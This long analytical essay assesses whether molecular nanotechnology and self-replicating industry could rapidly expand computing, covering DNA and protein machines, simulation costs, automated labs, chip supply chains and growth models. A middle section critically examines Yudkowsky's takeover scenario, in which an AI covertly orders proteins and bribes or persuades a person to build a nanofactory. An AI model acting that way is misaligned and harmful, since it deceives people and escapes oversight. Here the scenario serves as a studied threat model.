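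Researchers can also engineer proteins to carry out chemistry that living things don't use. In 2016 Jennifer Kan, Frances Arnold and colleagues altered a bacterial protein until it efficiently joined carbon to silicon. This weakens Smalley's objection about the limits of enzymes, but the products were small molecules in solution, which is still far from building a silicon crystal.

Designed machine parts are at an earlier stage. In 2022 Alexis Courbet, Baker and colleagues made protein rings that assembled around protein axles. Microscope images suggested that the rings could sit at several angles to the axles, as they would if heat were turning them. The parts had no equivalent of kinesin's chemical cycle, which drives its motion in one direction.

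DNA is easier to design with than protein because its letters pair by simple rules. In 2017 Xiaojin He, Paul Chaikin, Seeman and colleagues used DNA to make small rafts that copied themselves. A raft attracted matching pieces from the solution, ultraviolet light bonded them together, and heating released the new raft. The number of rafts doubled with each cycle, reaching more than seven million copies after 24. In 2023 Chaikin's group reported a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across that picked up parts, folded to line them up for bonding, released the product and started again, and that could also copy itself.

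The robot does several things that an assembler would have to do, including releasing its product. But it works in water, and the experimenters controlled every step by changing the temperature and the light. Drexler would not have minded the external control. A copy of his blog posts, *Fwd Metamodern 8 new items* (2010), recommends having ordinary computers direct large numbers of molecular machines as a good early solution. The bigger limitation is that the robot copied an arrangement of expensive DNA pieces that chemists had already made, whereas a cell makes its own parts from cheap ingredients.

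Molecules that copy themselves from simpler ingredients are much slower. In 2026 Edoardo Gianni, Philipp Holliger and colleagues described an RNA molecule only 45 letters long that can make a copy of itself from three-letter pieces. After 72 days the yield was about 0.2%.

Biologists have had more success by removing parts from living cells, an approach Jones suggested in his 2004 article. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reduced a simple bacterium to fewer than 500 genes. The current version doubles in about two hours, but needs a rich broth that supplies many of the molecules it can no longer make. Building a cell from purified molecules is harder. Barbora Lavickova, Sebastian Maerkl and colleagues showed in 2020 that a mixture of such molecules could replace several of its own proteins for more than a day. Nobody seems to have made a mixture yet that replaces all its parts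 and keeps dividing. In 2009 Jones thought that copying the way cells reproduce was "quite out of reach" for synthetic systems, and it still is for systems built from scratch.

### Computing with biological parts

Proteins can already do logic. As Jones explains, some proteins switch on or off when another molecule binds to them, and cells link these switches into circuits. The circuits are slow because their signals travel by diffusion. A protein takes about 17 milliseconds to diffuse one micrometre inside a bacterium, or about 30 million clock cycles of an H100 chip. Diffusing ten times as far takes 100 times as long.

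Molecular logic in solution is also less compact than it looks. A chip can use billions of identical transistors because wires keep their signals apart. In a liquid everything mixes, so each signal needs its own kind of molecule, and the designer must ensure that none reacts with the wrong molecule. Circuits also use many copies of each molecule so that chance events average out.

Researchers have built DNA systems that compute within these limits. In 2019 Damien Woods and colleagues published a set of DNA strands that perform a chosen calculation on six bits while assembling into a tube. They ran 21 calculations, opening the tubes and reading the answers with an atomic force microscope, and found fewer than one error per 3,000 strands added. In 2025 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian reported a DNA network that learned from examples to classify 100-bit patterns. DNA calculations like these usually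 take hours.

DNA does much better as memory. A base pair stores two bits in about a cubic nanometre, so a cubic centimetre could hold about 250 billion gigabytes. But a bacterium's copying enzyme adds only about 1,000 bases a second, so it would take roughly 12 billion of these enzymes to match the three trillion bytes a second that an H100 exchanges with its memory.

The human brain, biology's best computer, uses about 20 watts. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what a brain does, although he thought the true figure could be 100 times higher or lower. An Nvidia H100 processor needs 700 watts to do about that many. So biological machinery can compute very efficiently, even though a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second. However, a human brain takes about two decades to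 mature, and nobody knows how to load a program into one. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs started selling a research device that keeps about 800,000 human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months, but it doesn't compete with processors.

The most promising use of biology in computing hardware is to position better electronic materials. Carbon nanotubes make excellent transistors if they lie parallel and close together. In 2020 Wei Sun, Peng Yin and colleagues built DNA crystals with trenches that lined up nanotubes 10.4 nanometres apart, closer than lithography could place them. Another team found that metal ions left over from the DNA degraded such transistors, and that rinsing them out improved performance more than tenfold. In 2025 Aaron Michelson, Oleg Gang and colleagues grew three-dimensional DNA lattices at chosen spots on a chip, coated them with a semiconductor and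 made working light sensors.

All of these devices needed a conventional chip process for the metal contacts and wiring, so they would improve chip plants without replacing them. *The Next 25 Years of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2025), by the editors of the journal *Nano Letters*, seems to give DNA structures a limited role. It discusses new transistor materials at length, including nanotubes and semiconductors a few atoms thick, which, it notes, industry plans propose using instead of silicon in 2035. It mentions DNA structures only as a possible way to route light through optical circuits.

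Much denser electronics are possible in theory. Somewhereville's *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (2025) presents a transistor designed by Merkle, Freitas and Allis, with 7,694 atoms in 46.52 cubic nanometres. A cubic centimetre packed solid with these transistors, leaving no room for wiring or cooling, would hold about 2 × 10¹⁹ of them, some 20,000 times Drexler's cautious 1981 estimate for a molecular computer. Nobody has built this transistor, and no known protein or DNA machine could put its atoms in place.

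## Could an AI design it with few experiments?

No known protein or DNA machine could place the atoms of that transistor, but people have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible proteins. Some writers expect a very capable AI to find, mostly by calculation, a protein machine that could build machines from harder materials. The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. In his 2022 essay *AGI ruin*, he imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins. They form a "first-stage nanofactory", which builds diamondoid machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air.

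In earlier versions, the AI sent instructions to the protein device by sound and went through two or three more stages before it reached diamondoid. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week.

The argument has three premises: that people already know the relevant physics, that calculation can replace most experiments, and that the remaining laboratory work is quick. The first is true. Physicists have had equations for the behaviour of electrons and atomic nuclei since the 1920s, and accurate solutions match experiments. But nobody can solve the equations exactly for more than a few particles, so the argument depends on the other two premises.

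Yudkowsky supports the premise about calculation with AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that in 2020 learned to predict the shapes of most proteins. He recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could do this without planet-sized supercomputers. It's a good example because AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over half a century, instead of solving the quantum equations. Nobody has a similar collection for reactions between molecular tools and surfaces. CBN has published a handful of reactions, with a few hundred trials at most for each, and keeps its raw data private.

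The first step of the scenario is the most plausible, since AI programs can already design working enzymes. For the step from a protein machine to a diamond machine, an AI would have no measured examples to learn from. Yudkowsky accepts in *AGI ruin* that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would cost too much to use as training. He concludes that an AI would have to apply skills learned elsewhere, which means getting an unfamiliar kind of chemistry right after very few tries.

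He also calls the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would find something at least as good. A flaw in the chemistry doesn't refute his wider warning, because an AI might attack people in some other way. But the claim about computers depends on a fast way to turn matter into computing hardware, and most of the alternatives, such as engineered germs, wouldn't do that.

### Ten months with diamond

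The most detailed reply to the scenario is *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, which a computational physicist wrote in 2023 after asking Philip Moriarty what had happened to the Nottingham diamond project. Moriarty said his group had given up on diamond after ten months, with only a few poorly resolved images. On silicon, the operator can often restore a blunted microscope tip with a voltage pulse or by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. Diamond surfaces also take much more work to prepare than silicon ones, which need little more than heating to about 1,200 °C.

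A calculation of which tool holds carbon best leaves out these problems. The physicist thinks that theorists easily miss them and that the problems would slow an AI down too. CBN has since avoided the tip problem by using each tool molecule once and always having a fresh one nearby, but only on silicon. The essay was too pessimistic when it treated placing a single carbon pair as too hard and the research as fairly dead. One commenter replied that two or three companies were still working on it.

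The physicist guessed that molecular manufacturing was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it ever came. Advanced AI would shorten that time, but by less than many people expect, because experiments would limit the speed of research. Technicians work at human speed, and people would need years to build an automated laboratory to replace them.

Another commenter thought this answered the wrong question, and that the right one was whether a million superintelligent AIs could do it in a few years with the help of an obedient country whose people did the physical work. This commenter gave an 80% chance that a self-copying diamondoid factory is possible in principle, and 95% if it could use any material. They gave about a 50% chance that the AIs would actually build something like a very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that they would make it of diamondoid. The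 physicist put the chance that a diamondoid factory is possible between zero and 10%, but was more than 95% confident that something self-copying could outdo bacteria.

Both admitted that these numbers are guesses. They agree that diamondoid is a bad bet, and disagree mainly about how much laboratory work is left and how fast it can go. Suppose the 60-year guess is right and AI makes all the thinking and calculating instantaneous. If laboratory work is half of the 60 years, 30 years remain, and if it is a tenth, six remain. Making the laboratory work ten times faster as well would cut the 30 years to three, and the six years to about seven months.

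The commenter's AIs also have far more resources than Yudkowsky's AI, which works in secret with a beaker and a stranger's help. If the job needs thousands of experiments, Yudkowsky's scenario would fail first. In a related online discussion, someone who said they ran a molecular nanotechnology company pointed out that an AI couldn't just email a laboratory for the right data, because hardly any laboratory could do the experiments without years of preparation.

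### The cost of an accurate answer

The same person said that simulations took days or weeks and seldom matched what happened in the laboratory. A good reason for this is that the computing time for density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method, typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Chemists usually check DFT against a more accurate method, coupled cluster, and the computing time for its standard form grows with the seventh power. If both took an hour for a 20-atom molecule, DFT would take about six weeks for a piece of surface with 200 similar atoms, and coupled cluster would take more than 1,100 years.

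The company owner exaggerated in claiming that the most accurate methods can't handle anything larger than helium. Temelso and colleagues had already used such methods in 2006 to study a tool for removing hydrogen. Chemists have found shortcuts that ignore the weak influence of distant electrons on each other, and in 2013 a German group used one to calculate the energy of a whole 644-atom protein. But these methods are least dependable when a bond is half broken, and mechanosynthesis consists of breaking and making bonds.

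Simulating how atoms move takes even more computation. A program calculates the forces on the atoms, moves them forward in time by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeats. *Nanosystems* allows one microsecond for a single reaction, which would take a billion steps to simulate. If each step took a minute, the simulation would take about 1,900 years.

Machine-learned models have changed this part most, because a model trained on many DFT calculations can estimate the forces on atoms without repeating the quantum calculation. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released a training set of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The Berkeley lab said that models trained on such data could run about 10,000 times faster than DFT. At that speed, the computation would take about ten weeks instead of 1,900 years.

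An AI with a fast model could look for unwanted reactions that Freitas and Merkle may have missed in their 2008 toolset. It could search millions of arrangements of tools and surfaces, including ones no person would think to try, instead of their 1,620.

Models trained on DFT give faster answers, but they copy DFT's errors and add some of their own, especially for arrangements unlike those in their training sets. In 2025, to make DFT more accurate, Microsoft researchers trained a neural network on a large set of more accurate calculations to supply the term in DFT that nobody knows exactly. They reported errors of about 0.05 electronvolts (eV) for the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, much smaller than the errors of most versions of DFT. Most of the training molecules were small and contained no element heavier than argon, whereas CBN's carbon-placing tool relies on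 germanium, which is heavier.

Someone could extend both kinds of model to mechanosynthesis by running accurate calculations on small pieces of tool and surface. The company owner objected that nobody could tell how good the result was without experiments. Others in the discussion replied that a superintelligence might find simpler rules for a limited class of reactions, or learn more from existing data. That could happen, but there are few data to learn from. An AI could avoid many bad designs by calculation, but it would still need a laboratory to find out which of its calculations to trust.

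### Which bond breaks first

CBN's carbon experiments show how this works. After the tool touches the silicon, its two carbon atoms sit between a germanium atom on the tool and a silicon atom on the probe. The operator then pulls the tool and probe apart. If the germanium–carbon bond breaks, the carbon stays on the silicon, as the team wants, but if the silicon–carbon bond breaks, the carbon leaves with the tool.

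Cowie and colleagues used small stand-in molecules to calculate the strengths of the two bonds, 5.200 eV for germanium–carbon and 5.139 eV for silicon–carbon. By these figures, the silicon–carbon bond is weaker by 0.061 eV, so it should break and the experiment should fail. But the germanium–carbon bond broke in more than nine out of ten trials.

The gap was too small to trust because even good versions of DFT, like the one the team used, are often wrong by around 0.1 eV for bond strengths. The true order could easily be the reverse. The team described the two values as nearly equal and did not treat them as a forecast. An AI that ranked tools by these numbers alone would have rejected one that works.

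Even perfect figures might not have settled the question, because pulling tests force as well as energy. In a simple standard model of a bond, the greatest force it can withstand is

F = √(kD ÷ 8)

where D is the energy needed to break the bond and k is its stiffness. Both bonds in the chain feel roughly the same pull, so the one with the smaller value of k × D should go first. The silicon–carbon bond would need to be only 1.2% stiffer than the germanium–carbon bond to outlast it, and in ordinary molecules it usually is. This may explain part of the result, though the model ignores the angle of the pull and the rest of the tool.

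The silicon atom's surroundings also matter. The two calculated bond strengths leave out the bonds that hold the atom in place, so they can't explain why the same tool did so much worse on bare silicon.

In the team's fuller simulation, which treated the reacting atoms with DFT and the rest more crudely, the germanium–carbon bond does break. The paper's main text doesn't say whether the team ran this simulation before or after the experiment. A simulation that reproduces a known result is useful, but an AI working without a laboratory would need simulations that predict results correctly in advance.

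All this is weak evidence against prediction in general, because a near-tie is the hardest case to predict. A designer can look for reactions where the gap is wide. Blue and colleagues did something like this with the carbon version of their tool, which never released its carbon pair. But using only wide gaps leaves fewer reactions to choose from, and Smalley's best objection was that few reactions would be usable.

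The result also bears on the germanium tool for diamond, which usually failed in the first simulations and succeeded in later ones. In the first calculations, the atoms had about 1 eV more energy with the carbon pair left on the diamond than with it pulled off again. The physicist who wrote the 2023 essay thought it very unlikely that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy state. CBN's tool shows that pulling can favour the higher-energy state when the two energies are nearly equal, but nobody has tested whether it can do so when they differ by 1 eV.

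### Laboratories that run themselves

If experiments set the pace, progress depends partly on how far automation can speed them up. The best recent example at the scale of single molecules is from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko et al., 2025), an AI system operates a scanning tunneling microscope. One program finds carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface and assigns each to a target. A second program chooses the voltage, current and speed for dragging each molecule, and learns from rewards for moving it closer to its target and for getting it within a set distance.

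The system arranged 37 molecules into a pattern that makes electrons in the copper behave as they do in graphene. This took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), a reprint of a US Department of Energy announcement. That is about 24 attempts and 40 minutes per molecule.

According to the announcement, the system worked for 25 hours without a human operator, but a person still has to step in when the tip becomes unstable. Narasimha and colleagues call their system semi-automated. During the build, molecules repeatedly moved the wrong way, probably because the tip had changed, and an operator had to repair it. The team also had to retrain the program after fitting a new tip. Moriarty described the same kinds of problem on diamond.

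The Oak Ridge task is also much easier than mechanosynthesis. The system slides whole molecules across a metal surface without joining them. For one of its first structures, the team counted a molecule as placed if it was within 0.3 nanometres of the target, while the tightest sites in the 2006 diamond simulations allowed an error of 0.03 nanometres. Still, CBN's procedure of approaching, pulling back and taking an image looks easy to automate, especially since its operators don't have to repair a tip after each reaction.

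Other instruments are much faster. MIT (2026) announced that researchers there, at Oak Ridge and elsewhere had moved tens of thousands of individual atoms inside a material within minutes, at room temperature. However, the method rearranges atoms already in the material and doesn't add new ones to build a part.

Running many microscopes side by side would help most with measuring reliability. To be 95% sure that a reaction fails less than once in a million attempts, a laboratory needs about three million attempts without a failure. At one attempt per minute, this would take one microscope nearly six years and 1,000 microscopes about two days. Low-temperature microscopes cost very roughly a million dollars each, so 1,000 of them would cost around a billion dollars, which a large company or a government could afford. Showing that a reaction fails less than once in a billion attempts would take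 the same 1,000 microscopes nearly six years.

Parallel work helps much less when each step depends on the one before. Once a new tool has been designed, chemists have to make it, purify it and deposit it on a surface before anyone can test it. Suppose this whole cycle takes two months, and a useful machine requires 20 generations of tools, each based on the last one's test results. The work would then take more than three years, however many designs the laboratories test at once. Better predictions could reduce the number of generations, and faster synthesis could shorten each one.

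AI has already directed large sets of experiments in easier fields. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside cells, which an automated laboratory tested in six rounds. They said the best mixtures cut the cost of the protein by 40%. This is good evidence that an AI can plan experiments and learn from the results. But the methods for running the tests and measuring the protein already existed, while a molecular machine project would have to invent much of its equipment and many of its measurements.

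Measurement errors can also go unnoticed at first. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Chemists who reviewed the data concluded that it had made no new materials, and that part of the problem was software misreading the X-ray measurements used to identify products. CBN identifies its structures from microscope images and simulations, so an automated version would face the same risk.

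AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL merges AI, automation and leading-edge microscopes* describes autonomous experiments that work alongside human intuition as a goal the lab's researchers still hope to achieve.

### Forecasts, and a better way to make them

People who know the subject well have made forecasts for molecular manufacturing, and the ones that have come due were wrong. The 2023 essay collects several of them:

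| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1995 | Around 2015 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | No later than 2010 |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | 2000s | Parallel assembly by 2023, commercial nanofactories by 2030 |
| Author of the 2023 essay | 2023 | At least 60 years at the current rate of research, if ever |

The Collaboration expected to have mechanosynthesis, then programmed assembly of complex structures, then many machines working in parallel, all by 2023. As of 2026, CBN has mechanosynthesis on silicon and short programmed sequences, which puts it near the start of that list. The Collaboration never got the money it wanted, so we can't infer from the delay how long a well-funded effort would take.

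Expert surveys provide a little evidence. At a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants how likely molecular nanotechnology weapons were to kill at least a million people before 2100. The median answer was 25%, so the typical participant must have thought the technology had at least a 25% chance of existing by then. But the participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and few would have known much about surface chemistry.

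None of these forecasts estimates what would happen with a given amount of AI. Cotra's prediction of molecular nanotechnology a year or two after AIs take over invention does depend on AI, but Epoch AI points out that it rests on an unexamined assumption that a shortage of excellent workers is the main thing holding technology back. In its July 2026 essay, Epoch proposes that researchers choose a technology, define it precisely, state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AIs there are, how fast they think, and what equipment they can control, and then estimate how long development would take or what it would need. Epoch could name only one public analysis of this kind, Binder's work on solar power, and nobody seems to have done one for molecular manufacturing.

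To get around the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, Epoch AI first asks whether a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years. If they could, a billion smarter AIs could too. A negative answer would be less conclusive, because smarter AIs might find a route the expert-level AIs missed. But we would still learn which shortage, of ideas, computing or experiments, the smarter AIs would have to overcome.

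Such an estimate for molecular manufacturing would have to include how long it takes to make and test a new tool, how often the calculations pick the right tool, and how many generations of tools lie between today's carbon chains and a machine that can make its own parts. CBN could probably measure the first two within a few years. The number of generations is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a complete design for that machine.

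## Growth by ordinary factories and chip plants

Computing power is already growing quickly without molecular machines. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. By January 2026, the world's AI chips matched more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

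Part of this growth comes from better chips. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI processors, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

The rest comes from making more chips, and so far AI companies have taken over capacity that used to make chips for phones and other products. A silicon wafer holds about 50 working chips the size of an H100, so 15 million H100s would take about 300,000 wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, can process several million advanced wafers a year. Once AI chips fill the existing plants, their production can grow only as fast as companies build new plants.

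### What limits chip production

New chip plants take years to build and bring into production. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. In Japan, with crews working around the clock, the company took a little under three years. Once the building is up, engineers have to install hundreds of machines and tune more than a thousand steps until most of the chips work. An advanced wafer takes about three months to go through those steps, so each round of tuning is slow.

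Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML has shipped roughly 50 a year since 2022. If a machine exposes 150 wafers an hour for 70% of the year, and each wafer needs 15 exposures, it can pattern about three million H100-sized chips a year. Fifty new machines could then pattern 150 million a year, ten times the world's stock in January 2026. So lithography isn't the tightest limit yet, although phone and memory chips need the same machines. It would become the tightest limit if chip production had to double every few months, because ASML would have to double its output just as often.

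Some materials come from very few places. Chip makers need silicon with fewer than one foreign atom in a billion, and they grow the crystals in crucibles of very pure quartz. Most of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks, before chip makers ran out.

Memory was in shorter supply by late 2025. That October, SK Hynix, the leading maker of the stacked memory that AI chips use, said it had already sold all its 2026 output. Micron, another large memory maker, broke ground on a new plant in Idaho in 2022 and expected its first wafers in mid-2027.

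Electric power is also short. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, expected to end that year with orders and reservations for 80 gigawatts, about four years of work at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the power that all AI chips use doubled at that rate, starting from 10 gigawatts, it would reach the world's present electricity supply in about seven years.

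### An economy that builds itself

These shortages exist partly because building anything takes skilled people, whose numbers are limited. Several writers have asked how fast industry could grow if AIs and robots did all the work.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describe three stages of industrial growth. AIs first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally molecular machines take over production. They assume that AIs can already do all mental work. They expect output to double in about a year once robot factories can build more robot factories, and to double faster after that.

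People who expect much faster growth often point to fruit flies, which can double their mass every one to three days. In the discussion of Forethought's essay, someone suggested breeding small, fast-growing creatures and merging them, by something like metamorphosis, into large living robots that would build ordinary factories. Epoch AI agrees that the flies prove physical things can double that fast, but considers them weak evidence about what AIs could build. Flies also eat food made by other organisms, whereas a factory has to start from ore.

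The yearly figure has better support. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated it from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. His essay series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts by assuming that robots do all the work, that there is no other new technology, and that all output goes into more mines, factories and robots. He assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Robots therefore hardly slow growth, which depends mainly on how long steelworks, machine shops and power stations take to produce their own replacements.

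In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that the economy would double in nine to 14 months, allowing for construction delays and scarcer raw materials. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be about 20 months.

That speed applies only after industry has reorganised itself. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast, and Binder estimates that overall output would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. This would limit a build-up of computers early on, though AI companies could outbid other users for power.

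Energy is also the main objection to the yearly figure. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the world's recoverable oil, and burning coal instead would badly damage the climate. In a later part of the series, Binder calculated that in an economy running on present-day solar panels, power stations would take 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as was used to build them. The economy would then double in about 17 months at best, compared with seven months using fossil fuels.

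A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder raised a different objection, that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because whole industries would have to hand their work to robots and governments would have to let them. But the claim about computers is also about what is possible, so Binder's calculation is still relevant to it.

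### Solar panels that double in weeks

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder then asked how fast a power system could copy itself if engineers designed it only for that. He proposes a solar panel more like the plastic sheeting farmers spread on fields than a glass module, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It would have two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The whole sheet would weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last only a year, which is long enough if the system copies itself every few weeks.

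A growing system has to earn back the energy it cost to make. At today's energy costs for materials, panels with batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line would do so in 10.4 days. The smelters and factories also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they are always new, so they have had little time to repay it. Counting them gives the condition

10.4g + 154g² = 1

where g is the growth rate per day. Solving it gives 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to make materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. Binder's four versions of the design range from nine to 23 days. Even with factories as heavy as today's, his figure is about a month.

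These are limits on speed, and real growth would be slower. Perovskite panels of this kind exist only at small scale. The battery depends on a catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, not a year. Binder designed the system with help from Claude, an AI model, and warns readers not to take the precise numbers too seriously. His general result is more reliable, because the energy needed is spread over many ordinary materials, so no single mistake would change it much.

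He raises the most important objection himself. A system that produces energy this fast still needs other products, and he thinks vehicles, robots and silicon chips could hold it back because their supply chains are much longer.

### Could chip plants keep up?

The solar design contains about four grams of silicon per square metre, in the switches that raise the voltage. In Binder's calculation, the plant that makes those switches takes 151 days to turn out products that took as much energy to make as the plant itself. If it took ten times as long, the doubling time would rise only from 13 days to about 16. So chip plants would not use too much energy to keep up, but the long wait before they produce anything would be a problem.

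The effect of waiting follows from a formula of the same kind as Binder's:

g = r × e^(−gL)

Here g is the growth rate per year, and r is how many copies of itself a system could make in a year with no delays. L is the average delay, in years, between spending resources on equipment and getting output from it. During this delay, the rest of the system grows by a factor of e^(gL), so each new machine is a smaller share of the total when it starts work.

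TSMC's plants and equipment are worth roughly a year of its sales, so a reasonable guess is that today's chip industry could build one copy of itself a year if it spent all its revenue on expansion. Building ten copies a year would require far cheaper machinery. Binder notes that builders spend resources gradually, so the average delay between spending and completion is about half the construction time. That delay is 18 months for a plant that takes three years to build and three months for one that takes six months.

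| Average delay | Doubling time at one copy a year | Doubling time at ten copies a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 25 days |
| 3 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 18 months | 17 months | 6 months |

If chip plants take three years to build, making their machinery ten times cheaper would still leave a doubling time of six months, more than ten times that of Binder's solar panels. Robots should fall in between, because their parts are much like a car's and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

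Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would deliver about six million gigawatts, about 330 times what people use now. Solar capacity that started at one gigawatt and doubled every 16 days would reach that level in about a year. But several elements would run short first. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at about 100,000 gigawatts, and covering all the land would take over three times the copper in known deposits.

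A wafer's worth of H100s draws about 35 kilowatts, so using all that power would take about 170 billion wafers. If plants can now process four million advanced wafers a year, they would have to double their output more than 15 times to make that many in one year. This would take about 22 years at 17 months per doubling, eight years at six months, and just under three years at two months, and in every case the panels would be ready before the chips.

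The shorter times are hard to reach because chip production depends on thousands of suppliers. If one of them can't speed up, and nothing can replace its product, chip output will eventually grow only as fast as that supplier does. Binder responds to a similar worry about labour by arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move over from the other 19. Equipment is harder to move between tasks, since a cement works, for example, can't polish mirrors for a lithography machine.

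AIs would have ways round this. Older kinds of chip don't need extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML's machines use, and the plants that make them have fewer specialised suppliers. If such chips used ten times as much energy per operation, they might still be worth using in an economy with power to spare. Automated crews could also build at night, and wafers spend some of their three months queuing. The biggest unknown in the comparison is how much these methods could shorten the delay. Epoch AI wants people to study questions like this one technology at a time.

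### From today's industry to a planet

Emily Elhacham, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated in 2020 that everything people have made and still use weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes, and that this mass doubles about every 20 years. The Earth weighs about 5.4 billion times as much, so matching it would take roughly 32 doublings. Ordinary industry would need about 650 years for that at the present rate, or about 32 years at one doubling a year.

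Most of that 1.1 trillion tonnes is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, which make nothing. If 1% of it is productive equipment, the starting mass is 11 billion tonnes and the number of doublings rises to 39. If 0.1% is, the number rises to 42. At one doubling a year, a hundredfold error in the starting mass changes the total time by less than seven years, while a doubling time of two years instead of one adds 39 years in the 1% case. A molecular system that started at the size of a bacterium would need 132 doublings, but it could still finish sooner if each took days.

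Neither kind of system could complete all these doublings on Earth. Steel takes less energy to make than most metals, about 13 megajoules per kilogram. Solar panels covering all the land could power the production of about 15 trillion tonnes of it a year. Industry would reach that rate after about ten doublings if it started with 11 billion tonnes of equipment and doubled every year. Growth would then stop being exponential, and converting the rest of the planet would take roughly 400 million years.

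Going further would take energy collected in space. The standard analysis is *Eternity in six hours* by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), who wanted to know why nobody has seen aliens from other galaxies. To show how easily a civilisation could spread, they imagined people sending self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. About six hours of the Sun's output would power the launches. People would collect that energy by dismantling Mercury and turning it into a swarm of mirrors and generators around the Sun.

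Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They assume that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes useful energy, that a tenth of that energy goes into launching material off the planet, and that half the material can be made into new collectors. They also assume that each batch takes five years to process and put in orbit. On these assumptions, Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years. Including five more years to place the last batch, the collecting area would double about 55 times in 36 years, or roughly every eight months.

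Their assumptions also imply that a collector takes about three days to capture the energy used to make it, so the five-year step almost entirely determines the pace. If that step took ten years, the formula above would give a doubling time of about 15 months. Chip plants have the same problem, though collectors are much simpler products.

The weakest part of the plan is the machinery. Armstrong and Sandberg count the energy for lifting and processing rock, but not the energy or time for building the mines, launchers and factories that handle it. For Binder's panels with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line, counting the factories raised the shortest possible doubling time from about seven days to 13 days. Armstrong and Sandberg also admit that Mercury's hot core might be hard to cool.

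Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate that the launches would need six hours of sunlight depends just as heavily on a probe that carries a copying machine of only 30 grams, a guess based partly on acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into trees. Their cautious alternative is a 500-tonne machine that Freitas designed in 1980, which would take 500 years to copy itself. With that machine, the launches would need up to 11,400 years of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg expected people to develop self-copying machines and advanced AI over the next few millennia, so their plan is better evidence of what physics allows than of what an AI could do soon.

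### What molecular machines would add

If robots can do all the work, mines, factories and power supplies could expand very fast without molecular machines. Binder argues that molecular machines wouldn't make the power supply grow much faster. A molecular system that stored energy overnight and sent it across a continent would need the same kinds of batteries and cables as any other, and would still take weeks to double. If it used power where it collected it, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days, which agrees with the three or four days for Phoenix's nanofactory and its collectors. Growing from one gigawatt to collectors covering all the world's land would then take under three months instead of a year.

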